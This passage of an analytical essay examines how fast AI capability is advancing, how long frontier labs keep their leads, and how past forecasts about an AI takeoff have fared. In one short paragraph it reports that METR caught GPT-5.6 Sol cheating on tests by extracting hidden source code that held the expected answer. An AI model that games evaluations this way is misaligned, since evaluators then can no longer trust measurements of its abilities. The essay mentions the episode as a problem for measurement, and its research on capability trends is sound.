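Epoch had found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, so the gap had widened slightly. The true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests that developers can't see in advance, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* compared the two kinds of test and found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's four months, the real figure would be nearly eight. But private tests may also overstate the gap, because private testers often rely on outside companies to run open-weight models, and those companies may run them badly.

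The measured lag between labs also depends on the index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched the 3.4-month-old GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis index. On Epoch's index, the best closed models had passed GLM-5.2's score seven months earlier, in November 2025. Even the 3.4-month figure can mislead, because it measures the age of the matched ability and leaves out the leaders' progress since. By the time GLM-5.2 was released, Claude Fable 5 scored nine points higher on the Artificial Analysis index.

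Lags on particular skills are broadly similar. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months, but warned against generalising from those tasks. By October, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch also found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

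These lags are shorter than the first one. On another set of tests, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that it took more than a year for an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, to reach GPT-4's level.

### Why followers catch up

Yudkowsky's 2008 argument from incompatible designs implied that an improvement made inside one AI would stay there. But one language model can easily be trained on text that another generates, even if their internal designs differ. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama that it had trained further on the outputs of its own reasoning model, R1. This training transferred R1's reasoning skill to them.

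This technique is called distillation, and a company can also use it on a rival's model without permission. Mowshowitz noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI strengthened its protections against that when it released GPT-6.2. OpenAI evidently regards distillation as a threat, but the stronger protections don't show how much any rival has gained from it.

Ideas also spread when labs publish their methods or show that something is possible. OpenAI gave few details of how it had trained o1, but DeepSeek released R1 four months after the first o1 models. R1 scored above o1-preview and 3 points below the full o1, and DeepSeek published an account of its method. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) presents an economic model of three racing labs. If every lab in the model published its findings immediately, all three would work from the same frontier and none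 could get ahead. Gan adds that real releases come with a delay and that labs keep some of their research private. Leads of a few months are about what one would expect under those conditions.

Researchers also carry knowledge between companies, including knowledge that never appears in a paper. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was about 12 points behind the best model on Epoch's index. Meta then set up a new lab, partly with researchers hired from rivals, and a year later its Muse Spark was a little over 3 points behind. Meta also spent heavily that year, so the hiring may explain only some of the recovery.

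Labs behind the leader can also get money and hardware. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every frontier lab (a company or institute that trains models at or near the best current level), and Google rents its own chips to Anthropic, so a leader can't easily keep better hardware to itself. A leader's success also shows investors which products are worth paying for. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work. But by August 2026 they thought that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue.

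Most of these channels are open because the labs sell their models. Customers, including rivals, can study those models and collect their outputs. A lab that worked in secret, like Hanson's UberTool, would be much harder to follow, but it would have to pay for its chips without income from customers. So far no leading lab has done this, though several have started to withhold particular models.

### What public rankings miss

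Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs. Epoch estimates that xAI used about 5×10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, and OpenAI about 4×10²⁶ to train GPT-4.5. DeepSeek used about 10²⁵ to train V4 Pro, its flagship of April 2026, or one-fiftieth as much as xAI used for Grok 4. If progress depends mainly on computing power, most AI developers already can't compete for first place.

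But computing power hasn't determined which of the large companies leads. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it scored 5 points lower than o1, which was already two months old. Grok 4 only equalled o3, a model three months older. About nine months after Grok 4, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored higher than it did, despite a much smaller training run. Epoch calls its compute figure for Grok 4 speculative and gives none for the leading models of 2026, so the evidence for the most recent period is thin. Labs also need chips for experiments, and would need many more if AI systems did most of the research. Because computing power is concentrated, any project that pulled away would probably be one of a handful, but this doesn't make it likely that any of them will pull away.

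Unreleased models are a more serious problem for measuring leads. Epoch's list for July 2026 includes Google's AI co-mathematician and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but has no score for either. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as a model for selected partners only. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released.

OpenAI also keeps some abilities of its released models from most users. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to cross what OpenAI calls its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and build working attacks on them largely by itself. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, OpenAI restricted the most dangerous of these capabilities to a small group of vetted users. It then abandoned the planned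 release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, as Live Science reported in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. That news came in late September, seven weeks before GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale, so for at least that long OpenAI had a newer model than any its customers could use.

A lab that holds back a model is further ahead than it appears only if it waits longer than its rivals, which may be holding models back too. Suppose two labs release equally good models on the same day, but one finished training a month earlier and the other five months earlier. The second lab may be four months ahead, and no public ranking would show it. A lab that rushes out its best model can also seem to lead a more cautious rival that has something better.

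The public record therefore can't rule out a hidden lead of several months, but one of several years is much less plausible. The lab would have to keep its lead even as staff moved between companies, and leave its best work unsold while competitors took its customers. Epoch's comparison of open and closed models has the same limitation, since it covers only models with enough public test results to score.

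### What a few months are worth

No lab has had a lead long enough to allow the multi-year safety delays in MIRI's 2017 picture of a good outcome. Even in 2023, when the leader had the largest lead on record, OpenAI would have lost first place if it had paused for twelve months. In 2026, a three-month pause could have been enough for the leading lab to lose its place.

It is much harder to say whether a lead of months could give a decisive strategic advantage. GPT-4 couldn't have let OpenAI overpower anyone, however long its rivals took to match it. OpenAI's year in front is therefore good evidence about how fast competitors can copy a useful product, but it gives almost no evidence about what a company or government could do with a year's lead in AI that could disable other countries' defences.

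The value of a lead depends on what the leader can do before others catch up. Cyber capabilities are the closest example so far of an ability that makes a short lead valuable. If open-weight models are six or seven months behind, whoever has the best closed model has about half a year to attack systems, or to repair them, before everyone has the same tools. The other leading labs are closer behind than that, and breaking into computers is much less than overpowering every rival and every army. But six months would be a long lead in an ability that was decisive.

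A lead of a fixed number of months also becomes a larger lead in capability if progress speeds up. In the scenario Gan uses, takeoff lasts 18 months, and half of the capability gain comes in the last three. A lab three months ahead would finish takeoff when its nearest rival was halfway through that gain. A lead like OpenAI's would stay as harmless as it has been only if followers caught up faster as the leader sped up, and some of the ways they catch up now, such as hiring researchers and ordering chips, take months.

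## Has capability grown smoothly?

Broad measures of AI capability have risen since 2019 without a large jump, though they have risen faster since 2024. Scores on individual tests have often risen sharply within months. The same models can produce both patterns because a test of fixed difficulty only measures progress near that level of difficulty.

AI Impacts, a research project that searched the history of technology for discontinuities, measured each one by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled. In 38 trends it found ten that each equaled more than a century of progress, including the first nuclear weapons. In AI, a jump of far fewer years would matter because the trend is so steep. OpenAI took 29 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so a jump of two and a half years would be like going from one to the other in a single step.

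### Scaling laws

Prediction error gives the smoothest curves in the field. A language model in training assigns a probability to every possible next word. Its error, or loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that the loss falls as a power of the computing power C used in training:

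L(C) = (C₀/C)^α, with α about 0.05

C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. A model with a loss of 3.0 would fall to 2.67 with ten times the compute, 2.38 with a hundred times and 2.12 with a thousand times. Over that range, the typical probability the model gives to the right next word rises from 5% to 12%.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues refined the formula in 2022 to L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28. N is the model's size, D is the amount of training text, and A and B are fitted constants. E is the lowest loss any model can reach, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable.

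A model's abilities can jump while its prediction error falls smoothly, because the loss is an average over everything in the text. Suppose one word in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. A model that suddenly learned arithmetic, going from a one-in-ten guess to certainty, would lower its average loss by only about 0.0002, too little to notice on the graph. The laws also describe one way of training, so they don't predict what happens when a lab changes its method.

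### The dispute over emergent abilities

Jason Wei and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that some abilities do appear suddenly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On three-digit addition, for example, GPT-3's scores stayed near zero while training compute grew by orders of magnitude, then climbed steeply in the version with 13 billion parameters.

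Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a nearly right answer. When Schaeffer and his colleagues rescored GPT-3's sums by how far each answer was from the correct digits, the improvement became gradual. With more test questions, they also found that small models did slightly better than chance.

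A task with 20 steps shows how this works. If the model has to get every step right, and the steps are independent, its chance of finishing is the per-step accuracy raised to the 20th power:

| Accuracy per step | Chance of finishing 20 steps | Number of steps it finishes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 3 |
| 90% | 12% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 |

Between 90% and 99%, per-step accuracy improves by only nine points, but the model goes from usually failing the task to usually finishing it.

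This explains the jump, but the jump may still matter. An intruder who needs 20 steps to get into a network gains nothing from completing 18 of them. On such a task, a slightly weaker AI can have much smaller effects, which counts somewhat against the gradualist view. But tasks vary in length, and the last column of the table passes through all of those lengths as it rises from 7 to 69. Automation therefore spreads steadily across an economy full of different tasks, even though performance on any single task jumps.

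*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Akshit Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small gains in accuracy per step produce much longer successful runs. It gave models the plan and all the facts they needed, so that only the execution could fail. Small gains did produce much longer runs, but the steps weren't independent, because models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, while models trained to reason before answering largely avoided it.

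Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) offered another explanation for sudden abilities. They trained the same small models many times from different random starting points, and on some tasks the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned a general solution and one that hadn't. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. A lab that trains only one very large model could therefore see a sudden leap even if the chance of success had been rising gradually.

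### The Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon

The essay *General capability* argues that capability has no natural scale. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is not 50% better at maths than someone who scores 4. Ratings based on the chance of winning have a clearer meaning, but they measure only the ability to beat other players. The Epoch Capabilities Index resembles IQ in that the amount of ability one point represents depends on the underlying statistical model.

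*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how Epoch AI estimates model ability and benchmark difficulty together. A model gets a high score for doing well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. In a related index for mathematics, Epoch gives the chance of a correct answer as 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ−b))), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones.

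Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two joined straight lines to the best index scores between December 2021 and December 2025. These rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The later rate is about 85% faster, which Epoch rounds to 90%, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier rate. Epoch didn't compare this fit with a smooth exponential curve. Its *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single bend.

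METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a human expert. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled professionals on most of its tasks, which are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard a task the model can do rather than how long the model takes, since AI models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people.

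*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) estimated how long people take to do the tasks that leading AI models complete half the time. It found that this time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2, less than four minutes for GPT-4 and, by METR's later estimate, more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. An exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in finite time.

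These horizons also show how much ability can change while prediction error changes little. Epoch estimates that xAI used about 260,000 times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for the largest GPT-2. By Kaplan's formula, that increase would cut prediction error by a little under half. Between the two models, METR's horizon grew from two seconds to almost two hours. The comparison is rough because the formula doesn't cover one kind of training used for Grok 4.

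In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time was 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. With the old tasks, it had been 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024, so some of the apparent speed-up came from the choice of tasks.

METR has reservations about its latest values and regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable on this set of tasks, because too few of them are long enough. In January it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it relied on estimates for the rest. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon ran from under three hours to about twelve.

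Cheating also makes capability harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on its standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating attempts.

Measured progress also depends on the required success rate. On METR's original tasks, Opus 4.5 had a record 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. The Decoder, in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, pointed out that its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models.

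Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. A week-long horizon roughly fits the trend since 2024, because going from five hours to forty takes three doublings and Astra came out a little over nine months after Opus 4.5.

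Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Ramez Naam thinks even the basic trend is misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites OpenAI's figures on the work its researchers give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the length of these real tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest. The objection is plausible because METR's tasks are tidier than most work, though the figures cover only four months at one company. If Naam is right, progress has been slower than the charts imply, which doesn't support the idea of a jump.

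### How ARC-AGI-3 scores rose so fast

The most abrupt gains have come on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that people find fairly easy and that models can't solve from memorised knowledge. François Chollet published the first version in 2019. GPT-3 scored 0% on it in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76%.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments and measures how efficiently it learns what to do. People can solve all of the environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported that the best model scored 0.5% in March. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the same standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test).

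Astra also scored 99.9% that day with a harness that used OpenAI's own features. Live Science reported that outside developers can't use this harness. Astra's scores with the two harnesses differ by more than the scores of the best models of July and September, so the software around a model can create an apparent jump in capability by itself.

Under Epoch's formula, steady progress could produce scores like these. If ability rises at a constant rate, the percentage of correct answers follows an S-shaped curve. It hardly moves while the questions are far too hard, climbs steeply as ability passes their difficulty, and flattens near 100%. The logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)), rises steadily. On that scale the three ARC-AGI-3 scores are −5.3, −0.8 and 0.5. They rose by about 1.1 a month from March to July and 1.0 a month from July to September, although the pace in percentage points more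 than tripled.

Three scores from different companies' models can't establish a trend, and efficiency scores don't have to follow the formula. The climb was also unusually quick. At about one unit a month, a benchmark score rises from 5% to 95% in six months, while Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* finds that benchmarks usually take one to three years to saturate. Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, called Astra "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance". He may be right about this kind of learning, but a rapid gain in one ability would move a broad index only slightly, because the index averages over many others.

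### Were reasoning models a break in the trend?

Reasoning models such as o1 are the best candidate for a discontinuity since 2019. Labs train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when a program confirms that its answer is correct. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that these models' gains came "largely without the need for larger training runs". Scaling laws for prediction error gave no reason to expect those gains.

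Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight kinds of curve, fitted to four measures of progress, predicted later results. On the Capabilities Index, METR's horizon and a mathematics index, two separate lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, so the data don't establish whether there was a break.

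Reasoning models put the frontier roughly seven months ahead of its old trend. In Epoch's earlier table, the best score rose from 132 in May 2024 to 142 in December, when OpenAI released o1. That rise took seven months, but at the old rate of 8.3 points a year it would have taken about 14. The first reasoning model, o1-preview, scored only 3 points above the best earlier model, which fits Christiano's argument that a slightly worse version usually comes first.

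This explanation may still hold even though Epoch dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview came out. Epoch required its two fitted lines to meet, so the fit could change slope but not jump. If scores jumped in the autumn, the best-fitting change in slope would tend to come before the jump.

A total can also accelerate while its parts grow at constant rates. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives the example of the companies' combined revenue, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. Reasoning models may have changed the capability trend in much the same way, by improving faster than other models and overtaking them.

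Epoch found no such acceleration on its fourth measure, WeirdML, where models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and reinforcement learning works best. A break in trend is therefore less certain for AI as a whole than for programming and mathematics.

### What frequent releases hide

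Labs decide how large the steps between their models look. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only the smallest of four versions because it was worried about misuse. It released the largest in November. The public saw gradual progress over those nine months, although OpenAI already had the strongest version in February.

Frequent releases have a similar effect. If capability rises by 15 points a year, a company that releases one model a year shows a step of 15 points, while one that releases every two months shows steps of 2.5. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. The newer model scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost, according to IBTimes UK.

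Small steps can also make rapid progress hard to notice. *The unseen acceleration* (Transformer, December 2025) observed that the longest time horizon METR had measured had quadrupled in a year, mostly through incremental advances in coding that few people outside software would see. Epoch accounted for the timing of releases by drawing a line between successive models and comparing its curves day by day. It still found an acceleration, so frequent releases don't explain that result.

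Smooth public releases could hide a jump inside a lab. The clearest sign of one came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos scored about 8 points higher on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index, a gain that had previously taken six months, according to *Over eight months of progress in two*. This would put it about four months ahead of trend. Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up depends heavily on where the new trend begins. It is 1.9 times if the trend begins with Opus 4.5 and 4.3 times if it begins with Opus 4.6.

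In November METR published a study of Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz thinks the scores of the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old pace. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend, because they show that progress stayed fast.

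Those models also came close together. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. Progress inside the lab, as outside it, seems to have come in a quick series of moderate steps. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either would make the acceleration look larger than it is. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

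### Which jumps the record rules out

No known language model has gone from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in a single step. Training compute has grown by a factor of hundreds of thousands since GPT-2, so if scale alone can trigger such a leap, the threshold must be higher than any scale labs have tried. No public model since 2022 has been several years ahead of the trend on a broad index, and the largest departures, o1 and Mythos, were months ahead.

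The measurements are too coarse to rule out much smaller jumps. Epoch's interval for o1 is about 4 points wide, which equals three months of progress at the recent rate. Its interval for GPT-4 is 18 points wide, which equals more than two years of progress at the rate at that time. GPT-4 could therefore have been a year ahead of the trend without the index showing it.

The record also leaves out some of the abilities that would matter most in a takeoff. METR only recently added tasks such as designing a useful experiment or judging an argument, and a single round of results can't show whether ability on them is rising smoothly. Progress that looks smooth on every test could still have abrupt effects if an AI becomes reliable at the last step of something dangerous. Nobody has measured what happens when AI improves itself without people, since METR learned that Anthropic's models still speed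 up research mainly by assisting human researchers. Yudkowsky expected the jump to come from that kind of self-improvement, and whether smooth progress beforehand is evidence against such a jump is a separate dispute.

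## How have the two sides' forecasts turned out?

Hanson's forecasts about how AI would be built have done somewhat better than Yudkowsky's, although Yudkowsky was right to expect AI before brain emulations. The record between Christiano and Yudkowsky is mixed. AI has generated large revenues before reaching human level in every area, as Christiano expected, but Yudkowsky won the only bet they managed to state precisely. Several other forecasts were too vague to score.

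### Hanson and Yudkowsky on how AI would be built

In their debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about many things that would become clear long before any takeoff. A 2023 scorecard covers eight of these disagreements. Its test was whether a reader who had believed Hanson would have been more surprised by the following fifteen years than one who had believed Yudkowsky.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict in 2023 |
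|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which would come first, AI or brain emulations? | AI | Emulations, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Could AIs easily share what they had learned? | No | Yes, once designs became standard | Hanson |
| Would better algorithms spread from one AI to others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
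| Would progress depend on large amounts of computing power? | No, algorithms matter far more | To a large extent | Hanson |
| Would AI need the knowledge people have accumulated? | Very little of it | A great deal of it | Unclear |
| Would simple designs work across many fields? | Yes, by his later account | No, by Yudkowsky's account | Unclear |
| Would AI need a few large insights or many small ones? | About ten large ones | Thousands of small ones | Unclear, leaning towards Hanson |

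Overall, Hanson's forecasts have been slightly more accurate than the other side's. Depending on how much weight each question gets, the result could be anything from a tie to a clear win for him.

Yudkowsky was most clearly right about Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge as millions of logical statements that a program can reason with. Hanson admired its size and expected serious AI projects to import it. Yudkowsky proposed replacing every English name in the database with a random symbol and seeing what the program could still do. A chess program would play just as well after such a change, but he thought Cyc could do only some counting and simple logic. Language models have since far surpassed Cyc without using its database. One objection was that neural networks had succeeded only as products, and that hand-written logic was still the way to real intelligence, though a slow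 one. This is less plausible now than it was in 2023, because models can finish tasks that take a person a week.

On brain emulations, both men gave very wide ranges of dates, so Yudkowsky gets only a little credit for the right order.

The questions about sharing bear most directly on whether a takeoff would be local. Besides arguing that different AI designs would be incompatible, Yudkowsky thought that even two AIs with the same design, each seeing an apple for the first time, would store what they learned in forms the other couldn't read. He expected this problem to get worse as AIs became more sophisticated. Hanson replied that new technologies usually appear in a great variety of styles and then converge, and he gave steam-powered cars as an example of the variety that disappears. AI did converge, and most leading systems now use the transformer, a neural-network design from 2017. An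 improvement to the transformer can help with text, speech and images alike.

Some readers thought the scorecard had this backwards. Labs often train a new model from scratch, discarding what the old one learned. Nobody has an easy way to transfer a fact between separately trained language models. Researchers can merge two models by averaging their weights, but usually only if both began from the same partly trained network.

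These objections show that Yudkowsky was largely right about direct transfer from one AI to another. But a rival lab doesn't need direct transfer, because it can use distillation or copy the method. Yudkowsky was arguing that improvements would stay inside one project, and Hanson's forecast was much better on that point.

Hanson also did well on computing power. In 2008 Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps on one from 1996. In 2011 the two men kept returning to the image of a "brain in a box in a basement". Hanson thought AI mostly succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to use old methods on a larger scale. People usually date the current era of AI from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. Its designers ran it on graphics chips, which let them make it much larger. From then until 2020, the computing power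 used in training runs doubled about every six months. The teams grew too, and OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4 has almost 300 names.

Yudkowsky's defenders replied that researchers in 2008 might have got a long way with the hardware they had if someone had sent them the design of the transformer. They also argued that running a model takes much less computing power than training it, and that people can run small language models on a laptop, although these are far weaker than the largest ones. Yudkowsky later attributed the dependence on computing power to the limits of human researchers.

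He may be right about what is possible in principle, since DeepSeek's V4 Pro beat Grok 4 with far less training compute. But someone who relied on his forecast would not have expected the leading projects to need enormous data centres.

Two of the unclear questions depend on what Yudkowsky and Hanson meant. Yudkowsky later said he had argued to Hanson that simple designs would work across many fields, since people can design cars without having a special part of the brain for it. The scorecard reports that a search of the collected debate did not find that argument. Yudkowsky did say there that an AI as good as people at biology research would have to be able to learn many other jobs, but that claim is about the breadth of an AI's abilities, not the simplicity of its design.

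The dispute over insights has a similar problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has attributed GPT-4's gains over GPT-3 to many small improvements, which sounds like Hanson's view. Someone who attributes most of the gains to the transformer and more computing power can just as easily say that very few insights mattered.

### AlphaGo Zero

The question of accumulated knowledge came up again in October 2017, after Google's AI lab DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. The program learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and reached a superhuman level after three days.

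In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. As he understood Hanson, accumulated human knowledge would impede rapid gains, but AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of Go knowledge and played better without it. Hanson's view also implied that no single lab should get far ahead, because AI would depend on parts built by many companies, yet DeepMind achieved this result with a simple design of its own.

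The speed also impressed Yudkowsky. Within two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than all of them, without any program having to improve itself. He admitted that he wouldn't have predicted it, because "reality held a more extreme position than I did" on the range between his views and Hanson's.

Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more of the simple, general tools that computer science had been producing for decades. Programs sort lists far better than people do, and linear regression makes superhuman predictions in many fields. Most useful software combines many such tools in complicated ways, and he expected the same of any AI as broad as the world economy. He thought the best evidence would be the complexity of the broadest capable systems, once they existed. He also wrote that progress averaged over all fields had been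 slow, and that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries.

Large language models, now the broadest AI systems, partly support each side's forecasts. One fairly simple design handles a very wide range of tasks, which Hanson's remarks about complicated combinations gave little reason to expect. But developers train these models on a large share of everything people have written, so accumulated knowledge matters as much as he said. DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II also had to learn from human play first. Reasoning models are a partial return to AlphaGo Zero's approach because they practise on problems with checkable answers, but they start as models trained on human text.

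Hanson's estimate of centuries now looks much too long. Yudkowsky's remark that reality was more extreme than his own position was fair for Go, but it doesn't apply to general AI, where progress has needed far more computing power than he expected and single labs haven't kept long leads.

### Christiano's economic test

Under the test Christiano proposed in 2018, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a full four years before it first doubles in one. The version AI Impacts records also requires output to double over eight years before it first doubles in two. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries and "moderate" for one lasting months or years.

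Christiano's argument for a slow takeoff was partly commercial. He argued that if somebody could raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, somebody else could probably have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that would merely transform the world, and earned enormous profits in the meantime. He expected people to see advanced AI coming and to invest heavily in it.

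In 2021 Yudkowsky answered that he mainly expected economic growth of about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. He objected to the idea that an earlier design with 95% of a technology should have at least 10% of its effect. His example was that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions.

Neither forecast has been settled, because the world economy has kept growing at ordinary rates and both men expected that at this stage. Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth every year until the world ended, and Christiano expected it until AI made up a noticeable share of output.

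Company revenue is an earlier and weaker test. In 2023 AI systems of this kind were earning about $1 billion a year. Christiano thought this and their growing range of uses were considerable evidence. He had raised his probability from 25% to 50% that scaling up deep learning (the training of large neural networks) would soon transform the world. Steven Byrnes replied that the first billion proved very little, because translation alone was a $60 billion industry and everyone had known for decades that software could take some of it. He thought AI short of AGI might have about as much impact as the internet and then level off.

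By August 2026 Anthropic alone had more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. That is about 65 times the 2023 figure for the whole field and more than the revenue of the translation industry, which Byrnes mentioned. The leading companies' combined revenue grew faster in 2025 than in 2024, so growth shows no sign yet of levelling off. This kind of growth was more likely on Christiano's view than on Yudkowsky's.

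The evidence is still limited, because $65 billion is less than a thousandth of world output. Yudkowsky also said that a company might make a lot of money from something like a superhuman translator for six months before the world ended. Christiano said that his view would not technically be proved wrong until AI's economic impact reached about $100 trillion a year. If revenue kept rising towards that level without anyone gaining decisive power, Yudkowsky's position would become increasingly hard to defend.

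Capital spending supports Christiano's narrower forecast that people would invest heavily before advanced AI arrived. Leading AI projects already had billions of dollars in funding by 2022, and the companies have since spent far more on chips and data centres. Spending is weaker evidence of what AI can do than revenue is, because companies must order data centres before they know what the AI will earn. It also doesn't distinguish well between the two men's forecasts, because Yudkowsky expected a deliberate AGI project to build the decisive system and had imagined an exciting result persuading a company's board to spend $100 million to scale it up.

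Steady growth could even fail Christiano's test, an objection that *A slow takeoff might still look fast* raises. A reply to it uses a simple model in which AI can replace people at any work, so total output is human output plus AI output. Set human output at 1, and let AI output start small and grow g-fold every year. Total output first doubles within a single year when AI output reaches the level a at which

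1 + ga = 2(1 + a), so a = 1/(g − 2)

If AI output triples every year, a is 1. Total output has already doubled from 1 to 2 when the one-year doubling begins, with almost all of that growth in the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output grows fivefold every year, a is one-third. Total output has risen by 33% when the one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though AI output grew at a constant rate.

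The leading companies' combined revenue has been growing more than threefold a year, though revenue isn't the same as output, and growth usually slows as companies get larger. But a takeoff could fail the test even if it were smooth by every other measure, and that failure would be a poor reason to say Yudkowsky was right about a discontinuity.

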